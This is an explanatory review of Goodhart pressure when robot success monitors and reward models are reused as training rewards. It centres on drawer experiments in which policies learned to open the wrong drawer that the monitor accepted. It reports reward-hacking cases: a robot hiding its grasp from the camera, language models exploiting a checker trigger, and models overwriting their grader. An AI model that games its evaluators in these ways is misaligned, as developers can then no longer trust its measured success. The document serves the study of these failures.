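# Goodhart pressure when robot monitors are reused for training and selection

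## What is a robot's runtime monitor, and how does its score get back into training?

A runtime monitor scores a robot's attempt at a task, either during the attempt or just after it ends. The score may represent whether the robot finished the task, how far it got, or how likely it is to fail. The obvious use is supervision, since a robot that is about to drop a pot should stop or call somebody. Because the score tracks success, developers now also use it to pick training data, to decide which version of a robot's software to deploy, and as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward.

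Every monitor makes mistakes, so a process that keeps whatever scores well will keep some failures along with the real successes. Goodhart pressure is the tendency of optimisation or selection on a score to favour behaviour that scores well without meeting the goal. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control.

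### Policies, rollouts and the wrong drawer

A robot's policy is the learned program that turns camera images, the robot's state and an instruction in ordinary language into actions. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers make by taking a vision-language model already trained on large amounts of images and text and training it further to output robot actions. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a policy runs. The policy outputs a chunk of actions for the next several timesteps, the robot executes the first part, and the policy then plans a new chunk from fresh images. One recorded attempt at a task is called a rollout. *SAFE* summarises earlier evaluations as showing that VLAs succeeded on up to 80 to 90% of attempts at tasks they had trained on and 30 to 60% at new ones, which left many failures for a monitor to detect.

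Suppose a robot is told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and opens the upper one instead. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) set up this task in simulation and on a real arm. They call the result a wrong-object failure, meaning that the robot performs the instructed action on an object the instruction did not name. The ground-truth outcome is what physically happened. In simulation, the physics engine records how far each drawer moved. Luo and colleagues count a success if the middle drawer opens by at least 54 mm, and a wrong-object failure if it opens less than that and the upper drawer, which starts partly open, moves more than 20 mm further. On real hardware, the ground-truth outcome has to come from a measurement or from a person labelling carefully.

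Scoring the upper-drawer rollout as a success is a false acceptance, and scoring a rollout that does open the middle drawer as a failure is a false rejection. The more common terms "false positive" and "false negative" are confusing here because neighbouring fields use them in opposite ways. People who build reward models use "false positive" for a failure that was scored as a success. Gu and colleagues, whose detector raises alarms, use the term for an alarm on a rollout that was going fine.

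Both errors occur with real drawers. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robotics data, score rollouts from 1 to 5 against the instruction to pull a drawer out. The model gave a 5 to a rollout in which the gripper missed the handle and fell to the side with the drawer still shut, and a 2 to one in which the drawer opened. When asked to describe the failed attempt, the model correctly described the scene, including a can of green beans in the background, but it also described fingers closing around the handle and the box sliding along behind, neither of which the footage clearly shows.

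### The kinds of monitor

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 systems of this sort and describes each as a function that takes a context and a candidate and returns a score. The context is what the robot observed plus the goal. The candidate can range from a single chunk of actions to a whole policy, and the score can be a yes or no, a number, several numbers or a probability distribution.

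A success detector takes images and an instruction and outputs whether the robot completed the task. SuccessVQA classifies single images or short clips, then combines the results into one verdict for the whole episode. AutoEval, a system for running robot trials unattended, runs the policy for a fixed time and passes the final state to a learned classifier. In simulation, the detector can be a few lines of code. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks, defines each goal as a true-or-false condition on the simulator's state. These conditions need exact object positions, which cameras can only estimate, so they do not carry over to a real kitchen.

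Progress models take the same inputs but produce a finer output, usually a number for each frame. GVL shuffles the frames of a rollout and uses an off-the-shelf vision-language model to estimate a completion percentage for each. TOPReward prompts such a model with a question about whether the trajectory completes the task and uses the likelihood of the answer "true" as its score. A reward model is any learned model whose score developers use, or mean to use, as the reward in reinforcement learning, so progress models and reward models overlap heavily.

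Failure detectors run during the rollout and output a score that rises as failure becomes more likely. SAFE, the detector that Gu and colleagues built, takes its input from the VLA's internal features, the numbers inside the network shortly before it produces an action, rather than from the video itself. A small network of one or two layers turns the history of these features into a single score. When the score crosses a threshold, the robot aborts or a person takes over. Conformal prediction, a statistical procedure, sets the threshold based on how high the score climbs in a calibration set of successful rollouts, so that at most a chosen share of new successful rollouts will cross it. This guarantee covers only false alarms, and it assumes that new rollouts come from the same pool as the calibration set. On simulated tasks absent from its training, the better of SAFE's two versions averaged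 78 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is a perfect separation of failures from successes.

An uncertainty score needs only the policy's own predictions. It might measure how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible actions, or how much several sampled action chunks disagree. A policy that reaches confidently for the upper drawer would get a low uncertainty score. Wan and colleagues object more generally that such scores measure whether behaviour looks reliable or familiar to the policy, so a familiar-looking failure can pass. Some monitors combine approaches. Sentinel, for example, checks the policy's action predictions for erratic changes and separately queries a vision-language model about whether the task is still progressing.

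### RoboReward and Robometer

Much of the evidence on reusing scores in robotics concerns two reward models from 2026, both fine-tuned from Alibaba's open Qwen3-VL models.

RoboReward, by Lee and colleagues, takes an instruction and the video of a complete rollout and outputs a whole number from 1 to 5. It has versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A 5 means that the final state meets every requirement, and a 1 means no goal-relevant change. The prompt that Lee and colleagues used to check their training labels lists handling the wrong object as the example of a 1, so the upper-drawer rollout should get a 1. But the prompt later lists wrong object identity as an example of an error that merits a 3, which makes the correct score less clear.

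Public robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, which teach a model little about failure. Lee and colleagues created failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction was to clean the pot, and a partial success if it was to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short. Training without these manufactured failures raised the smaller model's average error on a benchmark of human-checked episodes from 0.845 to 1.450 points on the five-point scale. The 8-billion-parameter model, which was trained with them, had the lowest error of the 22 models compared, at 0.665.

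*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that takes an instruction and one or two videos. For every frame of the first video, it estimates progress between 0 and 1 and the probability that the task is complete. If there is a second video, it also outputs a preference for one attempt over the other. Each frame's estimates depend only on that frame and earlier ones, so they are available while the robot is still moving.

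On an expert demonstration of *T* frames, the progress target at frame *t* is *t*/*T*, and the success target is 0 until the last frame, where it is 1. Failed attempts have no such clean labels, but the preference output can still be trained on them, because training it requires only knowing that the demonstration is better than the failure. Liang and colleagues also create comparisons by playing stretches of video backwards and by pairing a video with the instruction for a different task. For these mismatched pairs, the progress target is zero throughout.

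That zero target should apply when a robot opens the upper drawer instead of the requested one. In practice, this presumably depends on how often the training pairs are as similar as two neighbouring drawers. Liang and colleagues draw the pairs from across a dataset of over a million trajectories and 21 kinds of robot, so most of the contrasts are probably much cruder. In the example Luo and colleagues show, Robometer scored a rollout that opened the upper drawer as highly as one that opened the requested drawer.

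To use the models as rewards, Luo and colleagues give Robometer eight frames of the rollout and take its success probability at the last frame. For RoboReward, they take the expected value of the 1-to-5 score and rescale it to between 0 and 1. Both rewards are based on images. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer has no direct access to properties such as contact forces, grasp stability and compliance, so a failure that depends on them may go unrecognised until it becomes visible.

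The two models also share training data, despite their separate origins. The appendix to *Robometer* (2026) lists RoboReward's training set of 45,072 trajectories as part of Robometer's training data, along with 8,677 failed rollouts from AutoEval. Anyone who trains a policy with one model and checks it with the other should expect the two to share some errors.

### One score, several jobs

Liang and colleagues offer a single model, Robometer, for four jobs. In online reinforcement learning, where the robot learns from fresh attempts, Robometer's progress estimate supplies the reward and its success probability ends the episode, so people only have to reset the scene. In offline reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from stored recordings, Robometer scores a mixture of expert and clumsy ones. For data filtering, they searched a store of unlabelled recordings for the 100 segments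 that best fitted an instruction and trained a policy on those. Policies improved in all three of these uses. For failure detection, they looked for inconsistencies over time in the per-frame scores, which gave an average F1 score of 0.81 on 100 rollouts across seven tasks, where 1 would mean no missed failures and no false alarms.

The trade-off at the centre of Wan and colleagues' survey explains why a team with one decent learned monitor will want to use it everywhere. They compare monitors on availability, meaning how few resources a verdict takes, how early in the rollout it arrives and how often it can be requested, and on credibility, meaning how much we can learn about the task from a high score. A person watching the drawer is credible but expensive. A written rule is easy to apply and can be very reliable, but only where the drawer's position is known exactly. A learned model such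 as Robometer can score every frame of every rollout, but its credibility depends on how well it generalises from its training data. Signals from inside the policy take almost no extra resources to obtain, but they describe the policy more than the drawer. Wan and colleagues conclude that credibility falls as availability rises. This is a judgement from reading the literature, not a measurement on a common scale, and rules inside a simulator look like a partial exception.

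The damage from a false acceptance depends on how the score is used, and especially on how strongly that use favors rollouts or policies that the monitor scores too highly. This pressure is weakest when the monitor is an alarm on a fixed policy, because the score doesn't change how the policy produces rollouts. If the robot opens the upper drawer instead of the middle one and the monitor accepts it, nobody stops the robot on that occasion. Data filtering also scores rollouts that already exist, but the accepted rollout then enters the training set as a demonstration of how to open the middle drawer. When a team uses the score to choose between policies and keeps the highest-scoring candidate, it may end up with one that often opens the upper drawer. The more candidates it compares, the more likely it is that the chosen policy ranked first because of the monitor's errors.

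The most demanding use of the monitor's score is as a reward. The optimiser shifts the policy towards whatever scored well, collects new rollouts from the changed policy, scores them, and repeats the process. A monitor used this way is the training monitor. A policy exploits it by gaining score through the monitor's false acceptances, whether or not anything in the policy represents the monitor.

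Wan and colleagues distinguish data filtering and ranking from use as a training reward. Filtering and ranking select among candidates produced without access to the score, so errors tend to average out and average accuracy is a reasonable standard. A training reward is applied to candidates produced by an active search, where one rare region of wrong scores can be enough to make it unusable. The distinction is less sharp if the accepted rollouts train the policy that produces the next batch, because filtering then becomes a feedback loop too, though a slower one. The survey itself describes systems that work this way.

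Wan and colleagues also put runtime gating, in which a monitor decides whether an action may execute, on the exposed side with reward. They reason that a gate operates in a closed loop on candidates produced by a search, with milliseconds to decide, and that its errors can damage hardware. They do not specify where the search comes from, but a likely source is a controller that proposes another action whenever the gate refuses one, or that samples many actions and executes the best-scoring one. Such a controller is in effect searching for inputs the gate accepts, and the gate will accept some of them by mistake. A monitor that only halts a frozen policy and calls a person does not start such a search. According to the survey, a failure detector's calibrated threshold stays valid for a frozen policy but weakens for one that has trained against the detector, which is consistent with this reading.

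### The hand in front of the camera

One of the clearest early examples of this problem in robotics predates all of these models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs without a hand-written reward. People compared pairs of short clips, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then optimised that model's output. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that on a grasping task, the robot placed its manipulator between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

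This anecdote is instructive, though the announcement gives no rates. People kept giving feedback as the behaviour changed, but the trick fooled both them and the model trained on their feedback. The remedy was to draw thick white lines in the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

According to Luo and colleagues, success classifiers were being used as rewards by 2018, and vision-language models as success detectors by 2023. Depth cues would not help much with the drawer task, because the upper drawer opens in full view of the camera and the error is in matching the drawer that opened to the one named in the instruction.

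## Why does optimising a monitor's score pull a policy away from the instruction?

Optimisation favours behaviour that scores above average, and a monitor can give above-average scores to behaviour that violates the instruction. How far the policy then moves from the instruction depends on which behaviours the monitor misjudges and on the strength of the optimisation.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

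*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which a measure and a goal diverge. Its examples involve school tests, wind gauges and snakes, but it is easy to imagine a robot counterpart for each mechanism.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting on an imperfect score also selects for the score's errors. In the simplest model, the score is true quality plus random noise. If a team scores 500 attempts at the drawer task and keeps the best, the winner probably did the task well and was also filmed in lighting that raised its score. If quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a rollout that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point above average in true quality. Selection still helps, but quality improves less than the score does, and this problem affects every inexact monitor.

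In extremal Goodhart, the score tracks the goal over the range people observed but not outside it. A progress monitor trained on ordinary demonstrations of opening a drawer might learn to give higher scores the further out the drawer is. A policy optimised for that score could then pull the drawer off its runners. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and regressional Goodhart to interpolation, and argues that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

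Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody acts on a correlation and the action breaks it. In successful recordings of a robot opening a drawer, the gripper usually ends up beside the handle, so a monitor may learn to score that position highly. A policy can then get a high score by moving the gripper there without pulling the drawer open.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. For example, a contractor paid for each accepted rollout could film from whichever angle hides failures from the monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant call the version with incentives a cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story in which colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them. The robot that put its manipulator between the camera and the object is also a case of adversarial Goodhart, if a trained policy counts as an agent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*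 (2022) limits adversarial Goodhart to policies that actively manipulate the score, and assumes that the language models it studied were too weak to do so.

The upper drawer example doesn't fit neatly into any of the four. The starting policy already opens that drawer sometimes, so nothing extreme has to happen, and the monitor's error is too consistent to be noise. The example most closely matches a case that Manheim and Garrabrant list as a worsened form of regressional Goodhart, in which the metric has an additional cause that its user ignored. Here, a drawer sliding open raises the score whether or not the instruction specified that drawer.

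### Optimisation as reweighting

A standard way to optimise a score is to maximise its average while penalising the policy for moving away from where it started. Write τ for a rollout, r(τ) for the monitor's score, and π₀(τ) and π(τ) for the probabilities that the starting policy and the new policy produce that rollout. The objective is

average of r(τ) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting one. For each rollout from the new policy, we divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the starting policy and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over many rollouts. It is zero if the two policies behave identically and large if the new one keeps doing things that the starting one rarely did. For example, if a policy opens the upper drawer instead of the middle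 one in 14.1% of attempts, and training makes it do so every time, in the same variety of ways as before, the divergence is ln(1/0.141), or about 2.

The coefficient β is the number of points deducted from the score for each unit of divergence. At β = 0.5, the penalty for switching completely to the upper drawer is about 1 point, which is more than the policy could gain from a monitor that scores between 0 and 1. At β = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.1, and the switch may well raise the score by more than that. The inverse, 1/β, therefore measures the strength of optimisation. With no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

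With the penalty, the best policy has an exact form:

π\*(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof for whole trajectories, the form that robot rollouts need. Rearranging the definition of π\* gives r(τ) = β ln[π\*(τ)/π₀(τ)] + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on the new policy, and the divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when π = π\*. So π\* is the unique best policy.

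Optimisation multiplies the probability of each of the starting policy's rollouts by exp(score/β). Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior and the score as the evidence. On that reading, a high score for the upper drawer is misleading evidence, and the policy updates on it as it would on any other evidence.

When optimisation is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The share of an outcome, such as wrong-object failure, therefore changes by a factor of about 1 + (its mean score − the overall mean score)/β. It grows exactly when its mean score exceeds the overall mean. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the same condition for language models that endorse a user's false beliefs. (They write β for the strength of optimisation itself, the inverse of the β here.) From their result, the change in an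 outcome's share is roughly

(1/β) · p · (1 − p) · (mean score of the outcome − mean score of everything else),

where p is the outcome's starting share. An outcome that the starting policy almost never produces therefore barely moves at first, however well it scores.

Optimising a monitor's score can make a wrong-object failure more common even if it scores below a success, as long as it scores above the average.

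### Success and wrong-object failures rising together

Before any reinforcement learning, Luo and colleagues' imitation-trained drawer policy succeeded in 17.2% of simulated attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Robometer gave the successes a mean score of 0.64 and the wrong-drawer attempts 0.61. The mean across all attempts was 0.32, so the other 68.7%, most of which made little progress, must have averaged about 0.18.

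For simplicity, this calculation assigns every rollout its class's mean score. At 1/β = 2, the weights exp(2 × score) are 3.60 for a success, 3.39 for a wrong-object failure and 1.43 for any other failure. Multiplying each class's starting share by its weight and rescaling the results to sum to 100% gives about 30% successes, 23% wrong-object failures and 47% other failures.

Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common, while low-scoring failures become rarer. The weak-optimisation estimate gives an 8-point rise in wrong-object failures, close to the 9 points from the full formula. A developer who checked only the success rate would see it climb from 17% to 30% and have no reason to suspect the reward. Successes and wrong-object failures also both increased in the actual training runs against Robometer.

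As optimisation gets stronger, a type of rollout becomes more common only while it scores above the policy's mean, and that mean rises. In this simplified example, wrong-object failures become more common until the mean score reaches 0.61, near 1/β = 9, where they make up about 37% of rollouts. They then become less common, but slowly, because successes score only 0.03 higher. At 1/β = 40, one rollout in five would still open the wrong drawer.

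### Success rising and then falling

Luo and colleagues also studied a second drawer layout, with a starting policy that earlier training had already exposed to both reward models. It succeeded in 23% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 16.6%. This time Robometer scored the wrong-object failures higher, at 0.70 against 0.63 for successes, and the remaining failures averaged about 0.13. The same arithmetic now gives a different course:

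| Optimisation strength (1/β) | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting policy) | 23% | 17% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 30% | 35% |
| 6 | 45% | 49% | 6% |
| 20 | 25% | 75% | under 1% |
| 40 | 8% | 92% | under 1% |

Optimisation first replaces low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-object failures. Once the low-scoring failures run out, the higher-scoring of these two outcomes replaces the other. Success peaks near 1/β = 6, by which point wrong-object failures already outnumber successes. On the drawer task, Luo and colleagues found that optimising Robometer's unmodified score reduced success in a restricted setup, where the optimiser chose among 24 fixed noise inputs to a frozen policy, but not when they fine-tuned the policy itself.

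Researchers had already seen this rise and fall in language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* tracked a "gold" score, a stand-in for true quality, while a policy trained against an imperfect proxy for it. The usual warning sign in that work, a gold score that falls while the proxy keeps rising, would detect the problem in the later rows of the table but not in the early ones, where success is still improving. The KL penalty also doesn't correct the direction in which the policy moves. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that explicit KL penalties yielded more proxy reward at the same distance from the starting model, but no additional true reward.

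Strong optimisation selects outcomes from the top of the score range. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure equal to the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors have only a weak effect, but if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. A monitor like Robometer outputs a success probability, which cannot exceed 1, so its errors cannot have such tails, but a few badly misjudged rollouts can do similar damage.

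A class's average score doesn't show whether the monitor scored a few of its failures very highly. Suppose one in twenty of the first drawer policy's "other" failures scored 0.95, and the rest scored slightly lower than before, so that the class still averaged 0.18. At 1/β = 2, other failures would shrink from 69% to 50% of rollouts, as the weak-optimisation rule predicts. At 1/β = 20, they would make up about 99%, nearly all of them from that misjudged twentieth. Shapira and colleagues give a theoretical counterexample of this kind, in which rare, very high scores reverse the direction of change as optimisation strengthens.

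### Random errors and errors a policy can repeat

Training against two monitors with the same error rate can produce very different policies. For example, two monitors could each score the first drawer policy's rollouts as yes (1) or no (0). Both accept every success and wrongly accept 17% of failures. The first accepts those failures at random. The second accepts all upper-drawer rollouts, which make up 17% of failures, and rejects all other failures.

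A random error isn't tied to any particular behaviour, so the policy cannot repeat it, and every kind of failure gets the same average score of 0.17. At 1/β = 2, an error-free monitor would raise success from 17% to 61%. The random monitor raises it to 52% and cuts wrong-object failures to 8%. With the second monitor, whose errors are systematic, success reaches 42% and wrong-object failures rise to 35%. Stronger optimisation eventually overcomes the random errors and brings success close to 100%. With the second monitor, the policy settles at about 55% success and 45% wrong-object failures, because successes and wrong-object failures both get a perfect score.

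If a monitor makes random errors, accepting a share *a* of failures and rejecting a share *b* of successes regardless of how the robot failed or succeeded, the average score of successes minus that of failures is J = 1 − *a* − *b*. While J is positive, learning still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. At J = 0 the score carries no information about success, and below zero it rewards failure.

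Most direct evidence comparing random monitor errors with exploitable ones comes from language models rather than robots. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of training in which an automatic checker grades a language model's answers. They conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that the model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. In one study, a model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 5% to 72% even though the experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 76%. In another, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and final accuracy was 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

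A less reliable trigger did less damage. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that when the "python" trigger worked 80% of the time, training slowed substantially but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the model didn't exploit the trigger. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage in these experiments tracked the trigger's starting frequency multiplied by its scoring advantage, much as *p* and the score gap combine in the weak-optimisation estimate. The starting policy opens the upper drawer in one attempt in seven, and Robometer scores this about 0.3 above the average, so both factors are present here.

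A systematic false acceptance can also stay harmless if the policy cannot learn to seek it out. Gupta and Joshi describe code tests with gaps that inflated the training reward but left accuracy on held-out problems unchanged. Random errors, in turn, can do harm, and one model collapsed when only 30% of rewards were randomly reversed. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used models from the same Qwen family. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) adds that robustness experiments tend to inject errors at random, while the errors of a deployed test suite persist on particular tasks. A monitor that confuses neighbouring drawers is more like the deployed test suite, so reassuring results about random noise probably don't apply to it.

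### Why accepting a failure usually costs more than rejecting a success

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, varied both error rates on a simulated robot arm. The arm received a positive reward if it brought its hand within a set distance of a target point and a negative reward otherwise. In some runs, the researchers randomly turned negative rewards into positive ones (false acceptances), and in others they turned positive rewards into negative ones (false rejections). The arm learned the task even with a very high rate of false rejections, but its performance dropped sharply as false acceptances increased.

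They explain that a false acceptance sends the arm back to a place that doesn't achieve the task. A false rejection only withholds credit, and the arm can still learn from the successes that earn a reward, though perhaps more slowly.

False acceptances did much more than slow learning, which is a little surprising because the errors were random. One likely reason is that failures far outnumber successes early in training. With the first drawer policy, wrongly accepting 20% of failures would make 49% of all accepted rollouts failures. Wrongly rejecting 20% of successes would leave a smaller accepted set with no failures in it. J is 0.8 in both cases, but a learner with a limited number of rollouts gets much worse examples in the first case. The training method probably also made false rejections less harmful, because it supplies extra successes by relabelling stored attempts as if the place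 the arm reached had been the target.

Lin and colleagues tested an extreme case of this asymmetry, a reward that is positive only when the robot's observation exactly matches the goal image. It never rewards failures, but it also leaves nearly all successes unrewarded. Combined with relabelling, it still trained policies about as well as a reward based on the true state, including when the task was to push a rope into shape.

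The asymmetry is smaller for language models. In a code-generation experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, with J held at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when false rejections dominated and 14.6 when false acceptances dominated, compared with 20.8 with no errors.

Systematic false rejections can still redirect a policy. Gupta and Joshi mention a language model that learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English. In the drawer task, a monitor that gave successes lower scores whenever the arm blocked its view could have a worse effect. Successes average 0.64 on the first layout, only 0.03 above wrong-object failures, so lowering their mean to 0.60 would make wrong-object failures score higher and lead to the eventual fall in success.

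### Limits of the formula

Reweighting can only move probability among rollouts that the starting policy already produces, so a behaviour with zero initial probability never appears, however high it would score. Real fine-tuning does not have this restriction, because each update changes parameters that affect many situations, and a policy can reach an entirely new behaviour through a series of small changes. By 2026 these new behaviours included one that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had set aside, in which language models overwrite the program grading them (covered in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis).

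To compare the formula with training, Luo and colleagues reweighted 512 rollouts from each starting policy, using individual scores instead of class means. They chose β afterwards to match the score gain from training, so the formula had to predict only how that gain would divide among outcomes. It predicts the direction of changes better than their size. For Robometer on the first layout, it predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failure by 7.2, while training raised them by 10.0 and 10.2. It was less accurate for a success classifier trained on simulator labels, predicting a 33-point rise in success when training produced a 16-point rise.

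The reweighting account also assumes that the optimiser can choose any distribution over rollouts. A robot chooses only its actions. If a handle slips one time in five for reasons outside the robot's control, no reward can make rollouts without a slip more common unless the robot changes how it grips. The account also leaves out how easy each behaviour is to learn. An answer containing the word "python" and a correct answer without it earned the same reward, so reweighting alone would have kept them in their starting proportions, but training drove accuracy almost to zero, presumably because writing the word is much easier than solving the problem.

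Finally, the overall mean is the right comparison for an outcome's score only if any outcome can replace any other. Luo and colleagues' second task was to stack a named cube next to a decoy, and the starting policy chose which cube to pick up mainly by its position. Stacking the decoy therefore competed with stacking the named cube, so both could score far above the average without both becoming more common.

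## What do policies learn when a monitor's score is the reward?

In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments, policies trained on a learned reward opened the middle drawer more often, but also opened the wrong drawer more often, by about the same amount. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot rewarded with a vision-language model's verdicts collected more and more reward without ever completing its task. Other robots have improved a lot when trained on learned rewards, but this doesn't contradict the drawer results, because success rates don't measure what a robot does when it fails.

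### The drawer experiment

The starting policy was a diffusion policy, which begins with random noise and removes it in steps until a chunk of actions remains. It had learned only from demonstrations, without a reward model. The policy does one task, opening the middle drawer, and acts on camera images and the robot's own state. Only the reward model receives the task instruction.

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the denoising part of the network, which has about 252 million parameters, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. In each training run, the robot made 5,040 attempts in 40 rounds of 126. After each attempt, the reward model scored eight frames from a camera that the policy doesn't use, and that score was the policy's only reward.

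The control runs rewarded true completion, which is the distance the middle drawer had opened divided by the 54 mm needed for success, capped at 1. They used the same starting policy, optimiser and number of attempts as the other runs. Luo and colleagues then tested every trained policy on the same 512 simulated attempts and labelled the outcomes from the simulator's state, which the reward models never receive.

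The table shows percentage-point changes from the starting policy's success rate of 17.2% and wrong-object failure rate of 14.1%. The 95% intervals extend 3 to 5 points on either side.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failure | Upper drawer opened, whatever the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

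Policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 25% of attempts, nearly as often as they succeeded (27%). Those trained on RoboReward opened the wrong drawer slightly more often than they succeeded. The difference between rewards was consistent across runs. Wrong-object failures rose by at least 9 points in each of the five Robometer runs and by no more than about 4 points in any completion run. When Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second machine, with three more runs per reward, the two groups again didn't overlap.

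The success column somewhat overstates the improvement, because a rollout counts as a success if the middle drawer opens far enough, even if the robot also pulls out the upper drawer. Across all eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, and about half of that rise came from rollouts that opened both drawers. The share of rollouts that succeeded and left the upper drawer alone rose by only 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 under true completion.

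Distance from the starting policy doesn't explain the gap in wrong-object failures. The Robometer policies moved only slightly further than the true-completion policies, with an average KL divergence of 2.46 per decision compared with 2.33. The definition of a wrong-object failure doesn't explain the gap either. Luo and colleagues varied how far the upper drawer had to open, from 5 to 50 mm, and the Robometer policies always had 8 to 11 points more wrong-object failures than the true-completion policies.

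### The reward model recognises the action but not the drawer

Luo and colleagues tested how Robometer's scores depend on the instruction by rescoring 3,584 stored rollouts with the wording changed. With the instruction "pick up the cup", the scores dropped almost to zero, so the model does respond to the kind of task. But when the instruction named the top drawer, rollouts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that opened the top one, 0.75 against 0.60. RoboReward also scored the wrong drawer higher, though by a smaller margin, 4.91 against 4.83 on its five-point scale.

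A policy trained on such scores gets a strong signal to open a drawer and almost no signal about which one. This fits what Luo and colleagues found when they compared each test attempt on the second drawer layout before and after Robometer training. Across five runs, of the attempts that had failed for reasons other than choosing the wrong object, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. So the training mostly turned attempts that had achieved little into an opened drawer, which was the wrong one about two times in five.

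The overall effect was smaller on this layout. Success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8, while a reward for each increment of true completion raised success by 13.3 points and left wrong-object failures roughly unchanged. Stopping early wouldn't have avoided the problem, because after 10 rounds success had risen by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7, and both kept rising at every later checkpoint.

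A learned reward can avoid this. On the same layout, the success classifier raised success by 16 points with no increase in wrong-object failures across six runs. Luo and colleagues had trained it on 384 labelled rollouts, some from policies that had already trained on learned rewards, and it gave wrong-object failures below-average scores. But the labels came from a simulator that records exactly where each drawer is, and a general-purpose reward model is attractive mostly because it doesn't need such labels.

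### Robometer's published recipe

For online reinforcement learning, Robometer's developers recommend a different reward from the last-frame success probability used in the experiments above. The robot loses a point at every step and gets back a fraction of a point according to the model's progress estimate. The episode ends once the model's success probability exceeds 0.6. The robot therefore does best by exceeding that threshold as early as possible.

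Luo and colleagues checked this success test on 4,464 drawer rollouts. It fired on 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of successes. It also fired earlier on the failures, at step 236 of 300 on average versus 295 for successes. This may be because the upper drawer starts partly open. Under this recipe, opening the wrong drawer is more likely to end the episode and tends to end it sooner, so it avoids more of the per-step penalty.

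Those rollouts came from a restricted set-up in which wrong-object failures were unusually common, so the percentages may not carry over to other policies. But three full training runs on the recipe's total reward gave much the same result as before. Success rose by 5.7 points and wrong-object failures by 11.1. The recipe's success rise was thus smaller than with the plain final score, and the increase in wrong-object failures was about the same. (In these runs, the simulated robot always continued to step 300, and the early ending entered only into the calculation of the reward.)

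### The same policies on a real arm

Luo and colleagues then ran the simulation-trained policies, without further training, on a Franka Research 3, a seven-jointed arm common in robotics laboratories. They built a full-scale copy of the simulated cabinet and reset both drawers by hand before every trial. They counted a trial as a success if the middle drawer opened at least 6 cm, and as a wrong-object failure if the task failed and the upper drawer moved more than 2 cm past its marked starting position.

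Each reward had three trained policies with 40 trials each, so every condition has 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Wrong-object failures nearly tripled after Robometer training. They were 14.2 points more common with the Robometer reward than with the completion reward, with an interval from about 4 to 25, so the size of the effect on hardware is quite uncertain. The direction is much more certain, since the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 9, 11 and 9 of their 40 trials, and the completion policies in 3, 5 and 4. The 6.7-point rise in success under Robometer is less certain because its margin of error is 9.2 points.

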